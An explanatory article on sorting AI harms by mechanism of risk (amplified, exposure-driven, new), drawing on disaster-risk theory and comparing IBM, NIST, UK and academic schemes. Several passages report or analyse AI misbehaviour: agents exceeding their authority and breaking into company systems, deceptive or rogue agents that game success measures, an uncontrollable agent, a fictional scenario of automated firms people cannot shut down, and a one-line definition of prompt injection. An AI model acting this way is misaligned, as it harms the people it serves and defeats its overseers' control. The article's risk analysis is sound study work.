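# Classifying AI-caused catastrophic and societal harms by mechanism of risk

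## Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, and the ways a risk can grow

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to large-scale harms, from fraud and cyberattacks to the failure of systems that people depend on. Researchers, regulators and companies sort these harms by who causes them, which sector they affect or how severe they could be. A classification by mechanism of risk sorts them by how AI changes the risk. AI can make an existing hazard more frequent or more severe, expose many more people to a harm, or create a new source of harm.

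The systems that matter most here are general-purpose AI and AI agents. General-purpose AI means models that can perform many different tasks and that companies build into many products. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

The ideas behind the classification are older than either. They come from people who study floods, contaminated food and accidents at work.

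### The components of a risk

In technical work, risk usually means the probability of an unwanted event combined with the severity of its consequences. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines it that way too. In an invented example, a large volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in a given year and would kill 10,000 people, while a small one has a 1 in 20 chance and would kill 400. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year from the large volcano and 20 from the small one, so the small one carries the greater risk.

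A planner can use that figure to rank the volcanoes, but needs more information to decide what to do about them. For this reason, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, find the AI Act's definition of risk insufficient. They apply to AI an approach common in disaster research, which splits a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

A hazard is a source of potential harm. For a volcano, the hazard is an eruption, and it is greater when eruptions are more frequent, stronger or longer. *Hazard*, an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, includes human activity in its definition, so a fraud campaign or a malfunctioning computer system also qualifies. The entry excludes armed conflict, which has its own body of international law, but Zanotti and colleagues count the escalation of a war as a hazard. The broader usage is more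 practical for AI because the harms at issue include deliberate attacks.

Exposure is whatever the hazard can reach, such as the people, buildings and roads around the volcano. Vulnerability is how easily they are harmed once the hazard reaches them. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, Typhoon Yunya soaked the falling ash, and the heavy, wet ash collapsed the roofs of homes and businesses. According to PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page of UNDRR's information service, these collapses caused most of the 300 deaths directly associated with the eruption. Stronger roofs would probably have saved many of those people, even with the same eruption and the same people in its path.

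Separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability is useful because each responds to different measures. Authorities can't stop a volcanic eruption, but they can reduce exposure by refusing building permits near the crater, and reduce vulnerability by building shelters, planning evacuations and storing food and water. With technology, they can sometimes reduce the hazard itself, as several countries did when they banned asbestos and took it off the market. Closing a bridge that shows signs of structural failure reduces exposure, and age limits on social networks do too, at least in principle.

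Zanotti and colleagues treat spam filters and antivirus software as reducing vulnerability, because they protect the user from whatever arrives. A spam filter could also be classified as reducing exposure, since the message never reaches a reader. The choice depends on whether the mailbox or the person is considered to be what is exposed, and analysts have to settle such questions before counting anything.

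UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) adds a fourth component, capacity, which is the resources and skills a community uses to manage a disaster and recover from it. Most analysts treat capacity as part of vulnerability.

### Where the three classes come from

The three-way division, which no single author proposed, draws on definitions of "emerging risk" that public bodies wrote to decide which dangers deserved early attention.

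The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) supplied the clearest definition of an emerging risk. Its Scientific Committee adopted the wording in July 2007, according to ISAAA's *EFSA Committee Adopts Definition of Emerging Risks* (2007). Under this definition, an emerging risk can come from a newly identified hazard to which significant exposure may occur, or from a known hazard if significant exposure or susceptibility to it unexpectedly appears or grows. EFSA's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* uses the same wording. Of 65 emerging issues that EFSA collected for 2024, it identified only seven as emerging risks.

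EFSA's definition does not cover a known hazard that only becomes more frequent or more potent. The criterion of increase comes from occupational safety. *Expert forecast on emerging physical risks related to occupational safety and health* (Flaspöler, Reinert and Brun, 2005), written for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), defines an emerging risk as one that is "both new and increasing". A risk is new if it was previously unknown and results from new technology or a change in the organisation of work, or if public perception or new scientific knowledge has turned an old issue into a risk. It is increasing if the hazards behind it grow in number, if exposure becomes more likely or spreads to more people, or if the effects on health get worse. *Scoping study for a foresight on new and emerging OSH risks* (Cox, Fletcher and Rhisiart, 2014) still used this definition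 and credited it to the agency.

EFSA counts a risk as emerging if it comes from a new hazard or from growing exposure to an old one. EU-OSHA requires the risk to be both new and growing, though it defines "new" broadly. Flaspöler and colleagues applied the EU-OSHA definition in a survey of specialists, 66 of whom returned valid questionnaires. The risk they agreed on most was lack of physical activity, which they blamed partly on screens and automated systems that keep workers in their chairs. Sitting was an old hazard, but people were spending more time doing it.

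The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a body in Lausanne that advises governments and companies, takes a looser view. IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) define emerging risks as new risks, or familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions, and sort them into three types:

- Type A covers new products, services or behaviours whose consequences nobody yet understands. Nanotechnology and synthetic biology are the examples.
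- Type B covers tightly connected systems, such as energy supply, transport and information technology, in which familiar risks interact and produce surprises.
- Type C covers established technologies in a changed context, for instance ageing infrastructure or operators who have grown complacent.

These types sort risks by why they are hard to foresee, so they only partly match the components. Type A resembles a new hazard, and Type C is often an old hazard that has become more likely or more damaging. Type B has no counterpart among the components, because it concerns how risks affect one another.

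Chabane Mazri, a risk researcher at the French institute INERIS, doubts that "emerging" identifies a distinct class of risks. In *What do we really know about emerging risks?*, Mazri (2013) compared nine definitions, including these three and several from insurers. He found that they relied on timing, change, uncertainty or the size of the consequences, and that no combination of these separated emerging risks from the rest. Familiar risks also involve uncertainty, for example. When vapour from an overfilled tank exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, experts had long known about that kind of explosion, but its intensity did not fit their models. In *(Re) Defining Emerging Risks*, Mazri (2017) concluded that emergence is an early step in the life of every risk. The IRGC guidelines are consistent with much of this view, since they describe a continuum along which emerging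 risks gradually become familiar.

This is a good objection to the word, but a weaker one to classifying risks by which component has changed, since that can be done as easily for old risks as for new ones. For AI, the three classes are as follows.

An *amplified existing hazard* is a kind of harmful event that already occurred without AI and that AI makes more frequent or more severe. An *exposure-driven risk* is large mainly because it could affect very many people or systems, even if each instance is minor or rare. A *new hazard* is a source of harm that would not exist without AI. Unlike "emerging", "new" here has a fixed reference point, a world without AI, so a hazard stays in this class even after people get used to it.

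The definitions describe slightly different kinds of things. Amplification is a change in a risk, whereas an exposure-driven risk can be large from the day a product launches, with no earlier level to compare it with.

The three classes also have no separate place for susceptibility, which EFSA names alongside exposure. Suppose that the same number of fraudulent messages goes to the same people as last year, but more of them pay. If the messages have become more convincing, an analyst can call the fraud more severe and classify it as amplification. If the messages are unchanged but people have become more trusting, losses rise even though the hazard is no worse and no one new is exposed. The analyst must then stretch the definition of one of the classes or leave the case unclassified. This weakness matters because many protective measures, including evacuation plans and training, act on susceptibility.

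### The formula and an invented fraud

PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* writes the relation between the components as a product: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. To put numbers in, it helps to separate the loss that each victim suffers:

**yearly harm = events per year × people reached per event × share of them harmed × loss per person harmed**

The number of events measures the hazard, the number of people reached measures exposure, and the share harmed measures vulnerability. Severity is the loss per person, which depends partly on the hazard (how much a swindler asks for) and partly on the victim (how much they have to lose).

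Governments use formulas of this kind. The United States Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) explains in *Expected Annual Loss* that it multiplies the value exposed to a natural hazard by the hazard's yearly frequency and by the percentage of that value that an occurrence typically destroys. It does this for 18 hazards in each county. To measure harm to people and damage to buildings on one scale, it counts each death, or every ten injuries, as a loss of $11.6 million.

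In a hypothetical example, swindlers run 100 fraud campaigns a year. Each campaign reaches 1,000 people, 0.2 per cent of them fall for it, and each victim loses $500. In all, 100,000 people receive a message, 200 lose money, and the yearly harm is $100,000. The table shows how the harm changes when the components grow.

| Change | Events | People reached per event | Share harmed | Loss per person | Yearly harm |
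|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 0.002 | $500 | $100,000 |
| Twice the events | 200 | 1,000 | 0.002 | $500 | $200,000 |
| Ten times the reach | 100 | 10,000 | 0.002 | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| Three times the susceptibility | 100 | 1,000 | 0.006 | $500 | $300,000 |
| All three together | 200 | 10,000 | 0.006 | $500 | $6,000,000 |

Separately, the changes would add $100,000, $900,000 and $200,000, a total of $1.2 million. Together they add $5.9 million. The other $4.7 million arises only because the changes happen together, so that each additional campaign also reaches more people, and the additional people reached are also easier to deceive. If AI alone had caused all three changes, the $5.9 million would be its marginal risk, meaning the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

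A new hazard adds a term to the sum, with its own factors. Suppose AI agents with access to customers' bank accounts start making mistaken payments. If there are 50 incidents a year, each affects 200 customers, and a tenth of those customers lose $300 each, the added harm is $300,000 a year, and the total rises from $6 million to $6.3 million. Simple addition works only if the hazards don't interact. They did interact at Pinatubo, so an estimate that added the harm from dry ash to the harm from an ordinary typhoon would have missed the collapsing roofs.

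Treating risk as a product is a simplification in other ways too. UNDRR's official definition calls risk a "function" of its components, which doesn't require multiplying them. Multiplying fixed numbers assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful for fraud. If swindlers who have been writing to a chosen list of likely victims start writing to everybody, the new recipients will probably be harder to fool, so ten times the reach would cause less than ten times the harm.

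A yearly average also doesn't show whether losses are frequent and small or rare and large. An average of $100,000 a year may come from 200 small losses every year or from one $10 million disaster every century. PreventionWeb calls the first kind extensive risk and the second intensive risk. The formula can give both the same number, so anyone concerned with catastrophes has to distinguish them.

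### Why the shares do not add up

The share of the $5.9 million increase due to exposure depends on the order in which the changes are counted. The wider reach adds $900,000, or 15 per cent of the increase, if it is counted first, and $5.4 million, or 92 per cent, if it is counted after the other two changes. The figures provide no basis for choosing one order over another. An analyst can instead use either of two sensible conventions. Averaging over all six possible orders gives 48 per cent, and comparing the logarithms of the multipliers gives 56 per cent.

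It is more practical to ask how far the harm would fall if one component returned to its old level. Starting from $6 million, restoring the old number of campaigns would remove 50 per cent of the harm, restoring the old reach 90 per cent, and restoring the old susceptibility 67 per cent. These figures are all correct, but they add up to 207 per cent because each assumes that the other two components stay at their new levels. The amount a measure removes also depends on which measures came before it. If the old reach is restored first, the harm falls to $600,000, and halving the number of campaigns then removes $300,000 instead of $3 million.

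Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with attributable fractions, the shares of a disease that they assign to particular causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* explains that the fractions for single exposures need not add up to the fraction for all of them jointly, and that their sum can exceed 1. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives the example of breast cancer, where some writers took a figure of about 25 per cent for the major risk factors to mean that the other 75 per cent had no known cause. They wrongly assumed that the shares of different causes must add up to 100 per cent. In the fraud example, the same mistake would lead someone who had heard that reach accounts for 90 per cent of the harm to conclude that susceptibility could account for at most 10 per cent.

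*Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease*, a paper on multiple sclerosis, uses the example of a rectangle, whose area can't be attributed mainly to its length or mainly to its width. But if two rectangles have the same width, the difference in their areas is due to length alone. Likewise, if only the fraud's reach has changed, the whole increase in harm is due to exposure. When the changes are very small, almost all of the increase can also be divided among the components: if three components each grow by 1 per cent, the harm grows by 3.03 per cent, and only the last 0.03 is open to dispute.

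Several components often change substantially at once, and the changes can have opposite effects on harm. *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe* covers 1,729 floods between 1950 and 2020. The population and economic value at risk grew during that period, but better risk management reduced vulnerability and largely cancelled the effect. If exposure doubles while vulnerability halves, the harm stays the same, so there is no increase to attribute to exposure.

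## Sorting AI harms into amplified, exposure-driven and new

For some AI systems, one component of risk causes most of the concern. Zanotti and colleagues give examples for hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

Hazard matters most where a single error can kill someone or ruin a life. A skin cancer detection system may distinguish malignant from harmless lesions better than a doctor, but it can still miss a cancer. A military system can pick the wrong target, and a biased system in a courtroom can help imprison someone unjustly.

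Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and advertisements that people see online, raise concern mainly because of exposure. A single recommendation does little harm, but popular platforms use these systems on all their users, so any problem with privacy, addiction or manipulation affects a huge number of people. Exposure can also extend to people who never use AI, because training and running AI models takes a lot of energy and the resulting emissions affect them too.

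Social robots follow social rules and simulate emotions, and carers and teachers use them with older people and children, including some autistic children. The risk comes mainly from these users' vulnerability, since they are more susceptible to harm than most people. A robot could malfunction and hurt someone, but more often it misreads a feeling or breaks a social rule. Exposure is also usually low, because the robots work in small, controlled settings.

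All three components contribute to every risk, so these examples show only which one contributes most in each case. A recommender system that exploits shoppers' weaknesses to sell them more, for instance, combines high exposure with vulnerability.

To place a harm in one of the three classes, an analyst has to compare it with what would happen without AI, because a component of risk can be large even if AI hasn't enlarged it. If the skin cancer system misses fewer cancers than doctors do, hazard is still the main component of its risk, but AI has made the harm rarer, so the risk doesn't belong among the amplified hazards.

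### Language models and the problem of scale

Large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions, have so many uses that Zanotti and colleagues call them "multi-hazard systems". The same model can give a patient a wrong diagnosis, lose an investor money with a bad forecast, write malicious software or produce disinformation. Other technologies, including some without AI, can contribute to many of these hazards, but language models stand out because one system can be the source of so many.

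Nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance. Zanotti and colleagues therefore describe language models as experimental technologies, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's term for technologies that people have too little experience with to judge their risks and benefits. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model for conversation, which was not a dramatic technical advance. But ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and it had a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022. Studying past harms helps only partly, because the next misuse may have little in common with earlier ones.

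Zanotti and colleagues suggest two ways to limit harm from unforeseen uses. Developers or regulators can restrict language models in critical areas such as medical diagnosis, which reduces the hazard. Developers can also first release a model to a limited number of users, which reduces exposure while they collect data.

Zanotti and colleagues point out that limiting early users may miss risks that appear only when a great many people use a system. Researchers can easily monitor a small trial, but they learn little from it about the effects on a whole society. A larger trial is more realistic but puts more people at risk. They see no easy solution and recommend continuous monitoring.

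A small trial can miss a risk because the fault is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. A trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of including a case, but 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. Developers may be able to find such a fault by running a longer trial or deliberately trying to provoke it. Neither method works for exposure-driven harms, which depend on how many people use the system at once, so limiting early users is least informative about these harms. If most of a country's students wrote their essays with the same chatbot, schools might have to stop using essays to assess students, and a trial in one classroom would not reveal this.

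### How IBM, NIST and the UK government label AI risks

Several organisations already label AI risks as old, worse or new. The closest match to the three classes is IBM's *AI risk atlas*, an online catalogue for companies planning to use AI. It pays particular attention to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or other content. The catalogue tags a risk as "traditional" if it also applies to older AI models, "amplified" if generative AI intensifies it, and "specific" if it is new and associated with generative AI. The paper *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) defines nearly 70 of these risks, and roughly half are tagged "amplified".

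The tags compare generative AI with earlier AI, not with a world without AI. This probably explains why IBM tags spreading disinformation as specific to generative AI, although people did it for centuries before computers. Older AI models mostly classified things and made predictions, and couldn't write a convincing article. But deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice, are tagged as amplified, and the catalogue doesn't explain the difference. IBM tags biased training data as amplified, biased decisions as traditional, and biased generated content as specific, so bias appears under all three tags.

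IBM's *AI agents* (2025), a paper from the company's AI Ethics Board, gives reasons for classifying risks as new or amplified. The board compares agents with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many agents run on. It treats redundant actions, such as repeating the same step without progress, as a new risk because agents can act. It treats misaligned actions, in which an agent violates human values or policies, as an amplified risk because agents act with more autonomy. Some misaligned actions involve deception by the agent, which would count as new if the comparison were with a world without AI.

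In the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines twelve risks that are "novel to or exacerbated by" the technology. It does not separate the novel risks from the worsened ones. Six of the definitions, including those for weapons information, cyberattacks and abusive images, begin with "eased" access or production or with "lowered" barriers, which suggests that people could already do these things with more effort. Confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content as true, is a better candidate for a novel risk.

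NIST included only risks for which evidence existed in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That choice probably favours amplified hazards, since old harms have a longer record than harms no one has seen yet.

In 2023, the UK government looked 18 months ahead in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* and judged generative AI "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". It expected criminals to run more frequent and more sophisticated scams, and people with little technical skill to carry out attacks that had been beyond them. It thought generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, likewise expected the technology to amplify digital, physical and political security risks, and they urged security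 officials to consider accidental harms as well as deliberate ones.

The UK forecast drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Its period has ended, and it does not apply to the AI agents of 2026. Even in 2023, the government thought it almost certain (at least 95 per cent likely, on its scale) that unanticipated threats would emerge. It also named some weaknesses in AI itself, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of a model's output by inserting instructions into the material it reads.

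### A sorting procedure in four questions

An analyst can place a harm by answering four questions about it:

1. Does this kind of event occur without AI? If not, it is a new hazard.
2. Has AI changed how often it happens or how severe it is? If either has increased, an existing hazard counts as amplified.
3. Has AI changed how many people or systems it reaches? If the risk is large mainly for this reason, it is exposure-driven.
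4. Has AI changed how susceptible those people or systems are? None of the three classes covers this change, so the analyst has to record it separately.

The last two questions are worth answering even for a new hazard, which has no earlier rate to compare with.

The questions are about changes caused by AI, not all changes since last year. If fraud increases only because more people bank online, AI has not amplified it.

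Reach refers to the victims of a harm, not the people who cause it. When AI lets unskilled people carry out cyberattacks, there are more potential attackers and attacks become more frequent, so this belongs under the second question. Exposure grows only if the attacks can also hit people or systems that were previously out of reach.

The table applies the questions to seven cases. Its entries are judgements about how each harm works and do not measure how much harm has occurred.

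| Case | Occurs without AI? | Rate or severity | Reach | Susceptibility | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | Yes, as impersonation by phone | Higher if cloned voices deceive more people | Wider if software makes the calls | No clear change | Amplified, possibly also exposure-driven |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes, as edited photographs | Higher, because realistic images take less skill | Wider, because an ordinary photograph is enough | No clear change | Amplified and exposure-driven |
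| Weapons assistance | Yes, from publications and experts | Higher if AI removes a real obstacle | No direct change | No direct change | Amplified, if AI adds anything |
| Recommender systems | Yes, as advertising and editors' choices | Usually minor for each person | Much wider | Higher if habits become hard to break | Exposure-driven |
| Companion chatbots | Only as dependence on people or other media | No direct precedent | Grows with the number of users | Higher if users withdraw from other people | New, or amplified on a broad description |
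| Job loss | Yes, from earlier automation | Higher if AI replaces workers faster | Wider if more occupations are affected | Higher if retraining can't keep up | Amplified and exposure-driven |
| Agents exceeding their authority | Only as misconduct by people or faults in ordinary software | No direct precedent | Grows with the systems that agents can use | Higher if people stop checking their work | New |

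Whether AI makes weapons a larger risk is an empirical question. In 2024 NIST cited research in which language models offered minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine provided. That finding applies to the models of the time. Researchers can test newer ones by measuring uplift, the difference between what people achieve with AI and what a control group achieves without it. If a model provides no uplift, dangerous information in its answers doesn't increase the risk from weapons.

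Companion chatbots are harder to classify. NIST includes emotional entanglement with AI systems among its twelve risks. People also become dependent on one another without AI, but a program that replies to a lonely person at any hour is different enough that an analyst could call the resulting dependence new. As with social robots, much of the risk depends on who the users are, but a chatbot can have millions of users outside any supervised setting.

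### Objections to the three classes

The first question in the procedure often has more than one defensible answer, because the answer depends on how broadly the analyst describes the event. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computers without authorisation, as agents did in several incidents in 2026. This kind of event is decades old if the analyst describes it as a break-in, but new if the analyst describes it as a break-in that software chose to carry out. A narrower description isn't always better, because any event is the first of its kind when described in enough detail.

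How people describe AI also influences which historical precedents they use, which can lead them to very different predictions. *AI is Both*, an essay on managing AI risk, points out that people who regard AI as another technology can look at cars or aviation, where societies adapted after a number of accidents. People who regard AI as something like a new species can look at the harm that Homo sapiens did to other species.

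Describing an event at the level where protective measures start to differ can make the choice less arbitrary. A company can deter a dishonest employee with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, but these threats don't work the same way on software. This is a reason to treat the agent's break-in as a new hazard, even though a firewall may stop both the employee and the agent. With voice-clone fraud, calling the supposed relative back on a known number works whether the caller cloned the voice or imitated it, which supports treating the fraud as an old hazard. Analysts can still disagree about which measures matter. This is the most serious of the objections, because analysts who agree on the facts could still put the same harm in different classes.

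The answer also depends on the baseline date. Suppose that people made 100 sexual fakes a year with ordinary photo editing, 300 with early deepfake software and 900 with current image generators, and that nothing else changed. The number has risen ninefold compared with a world without AI, and threefold compared with earlier AI, the baseline in IBM's atlas. A company that wants to release a slightly better generator needs to know the marginal risk, meaning how many cases its product would add to the existing 900, which could be close to zero.

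These comparisons don't contradict one another, so analysts can avoid most of the confusion by stating their baseline. But they can't always estimate that baseline. For example, nobody can observe what the internet would look like today if recommender systems had never existed.

NIST notes a harder case, in which the harm is a disparity between groups. Suppose that human loan officers approved 50 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another, and that an AI system approves 60 and 50 per cent. Both groups are approved more often than before, but the gap has doubled. Whether the system has done harm depends on whether the baseline is the old approval rate or equal treatment. NIST avoids the dispute by concentrating on examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system.

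The remaining objection is that most harms fall into more than one class. The table lists sexual deepfakes and job loss under more than one, and other cases can move between classes as circumstances change. If many hospitals used the same diagnostic model, one fault could affect all their patients at once, and exposure would matter as much as hazard. NIST calls the repeated use of one model for important decisions an "algorithmic monoculture".

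This is not a serious problem, because a harm can have more than one label. The classes describe mechanisms, and several mechanisms can contribute to the same harm. For example, AI makes sexual fakes more common by making them easier to produce, and it widens the group of possible victims because the perpetrator no longer needs an intimate photograph. These changes call for different measures. Developers can reduce production by making image generators refuse such requests, and people can reduce their exposure by limiting who sees their photographs.

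The classes are less useful for counting risks if they can overlap. The UK's forecast that generative AI would amplify more risks than it created seems to compare two totals, but a risk with several mechanisms could be in both. The totals would also change if an analyst split fraud into ten risks or treated all failures of AI agents as one. A claim that most AI risks are old is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the risks counted.

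### A separate framework for AI or an extension of existing ones

If AI mainly amplifies existing hazards, organisations may be able to manage its risks by updating the methods they already use. Andrew Grotto, a Stanford researcher and former White House cybersecurity official, argued for this approach in 2021, after the US Congress had instructed NIST to write a voluntary risk framework for AI. With Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci of Johns Hopkins University, he proposed that NIST adopt a "rebuttable presumption", treating AI risks as extensions of other technology's risks unless someone proved otherwise (Stanford HAI, *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?*, 2021).

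Grotto pointed out that credit scoring had a bias problem long before companies used AI for it. Self-driving cars raise difficult questions about who is liable for a crash, but courts and lawmakers have dealt with automated systems before. AI also runs inside and alongside older software, so a separate framework for AI could split the management of a single system.

He and his colleagues accepted that existing methods have gaps and wanted NIST to identify the gaps first. In ordinary cybersecurity, for example, specialists catalogue each flaw and rate its severity, and software companies then issue a patch. With AI, the weakness may lie in how a model learned its task. An attacker who understands a face recognition model can fool it with a slightly distorted image, and there may be no single faulty line of code to repair.

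Supporters of dedicated methods give more weight to such differences. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites Steimers and Schneider, who argue that AI systems are unpredictable and opaque in ways that risk management for traditional software doesn't adequately address. NIST published a separate AI framework in January 2023, but it takes a middle position in its profile for generative AI, stating that AI risks can differ from traditional software risks or intensify them.

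*AI is Both* recommends familiar tools such as audits and regulation, along with new methods for risks that could change society deeply. It includes job loss among the risks that need new methods, while IBM classifies job loss as an amplified risk. These positions are compatible because a harm with many precedents can still exceed what existing institutions can handle. Whether a hazard is new is therefore a separate question from whether it needs new protective measures.

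Researchers often adapt older methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests using established hazard catalogues, such as the MITRE ATT&CK list of cyberattack techniques, to think of ways people could misuse AI. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) analyses risks to rights in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and adds "response", meaning the measures already in place against the risk. Borrowing terms can also cause confusion. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although they mean different things in their original fields.

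Both sides accept that older methods are useful but incomplete, so much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Zanotti and colleagues leave open whether AI risk has features that require separate treatment. Grotto's presumption is reasonable for amplified hazards, because existing safeguards provide some protection while researchers look for gaps. The presumption is riskier for new hazards, because the first serious incident may be the clearest proof that existing safeguards are inadequate.

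## Schemes that sort AI risks by cause, and reviews that compare them

The terms "amplified", "exposure-driven" and "new" describe how AI changes a risk. Many published schemes instead sort risks by who or what causes the harm, such as a criminal, a faulty system or a company acting in haste. This helps to show whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Four of these schemes, published between 2019 and 2026, divide the causes differently, and some harms are hard to place in each one.

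### Misuse, accidents and incentives

In 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse happens when people use AI unethically, for example to make deepfakes for political disruption. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts also need a structural perspective, because AI can create risks by changing the incentives that people and institutions face.

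Their test is whether a change in one person's or organisation's behaviour would greatly reduce the risk. Misuse becomes less likely if a malicious person loses interest or access, and an accident becomes less likely if an engineer is more careful. With a structural risk, changing one party's behaviour makes little difference. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

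Their historical example is the First World War. Europe's railways ran on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. Some historians think this helped start and widen the war, though others disagree. The trains worked as intended, and nobody had misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar danger with nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the other state might fear losing its ability to strike back and so attack first in a crisis. AI would then raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They leave open how plausible this is.

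Incentives can also shape how people build and use AI. Before an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash in early 2018, engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash.

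This crash is hard to place in the scheme because it looks like an accident but has structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look at the same event from several perspectives, so this is a problem only when people treat the perspectives as separate categories. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents, and a category limited to risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Most accidents inside a company involve some financial or time pressure, so a loosely defined structural category could include nearly all of them.

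Negligence is also hard to place. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one commenter suggested that negligent but unintended events fall between accidents and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" can imply blame when a company has released a product. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault. If other readers understand the word as he does, calling the Uber crash structural would partly excuse the people who switched off the brake.

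Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside separated competition from carelessness in their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks. They ask which of four immediate causes lies behind a catastrophe:

- **Malicious use:** someone intends the harm, such as a terrorist who uses AI to create a deadly pathogen.
- **AI race:** competition between armed forces or companies pushes them to hand over decisions to AI too quickly.
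- **Organisational risks:** poor safety practices in an organisation lead to a catastrophic accident.
- **Rogue AIs:** the cause lies within the AI system. It may learn to score well on a measure of success without doing what its developers wanted, or its goals may change over time.

This division fits a case like Uber's better, although a single crash is far from a catastrophe. An analyst can record the pressure from competitors as a race and the disabled brake as an organisational failure.

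The scheme works less well when one cause leads to another. For example, a company might rush to beat a rival, skip a safety test and release an agent that its staff can no longer control. The race explains the rush, the organisational failure explains the skipped test, and the agent's goals explain what it does next. An analyst who has to choose one class will probably classify the harm by the last event in the chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the same complaint about the older division. The scheme also has no obvious place for slow harms that fall short of catastrophe, such as a growing dependence on chatbots.

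### What the creators expected and intended

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a scheme that leaves no harm out. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who list possible failures by drawing a tree of questions. Their tree starts with an AI technology that has harmed a whole society, and asks about the people who made it:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is *diffusion of responsibility*.
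2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the type is *wilful indifference*.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, the type is *criminal weaponisation*, and if so, it is *state weaponisation*.

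Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so every harm of this scale falls into a category. Critch and Russell admit that this alone doesn't make a scheme useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also leave none out.

Their example of diffused responsibility is the 2010 flash crash. Trading algorithms from several companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. No single company was responsible. They also tell a fictional story in which companies automate one by one because those that keep human workers can't compete. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they no longer need to serve people, and by then people depend on them too much to shut them down.

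The "bigger than expected" type comes close to exposure-driven risk. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a chatbot that gives advice about stress does well in a six-month trial, then becomes so popular that more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. It often tells users to distance themselves from the source of their stress. The trial had not recruited groups of friends, but now whole groups get the same advice, take it more seriously and leave their jobs or universities together. Critch and Russell conclude that an AI system should behave differently depending on how many copies of it are running. For example, a bot can send one person to Central Park for a pleasant lunchtime walk, but a million copies doing the same would cause a terrible crush.

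Even so, the type depends on what the creators expected, whereas exposure depends only on how many people a harm can reach. The owners of a large video platform know that its recommendations will reach millions, so if those recommendations turn out to be harmful, the tree places them under "worse than expected" or "wilful indifference", although reach is the main reason for concern.

"Wilful indifference" is the tree's weakest class because it covers everyone who expects a substantial risk without intending harm, including developers who work hard to reduce that risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. If that counts as expecting a substantial risk, the tree puts these developers in the same class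 as a company that knows about a danger and ignores it.

The tree's questions also concern the people who create a technology, not those who use it. Suppose swindlers defraud thousands of people with an ordinary commercial voice generator. Unless the swindlers count as creators, the type depends on what the generator's developer expected, even though only the swindlers intended harm.

### Risks from widespread use

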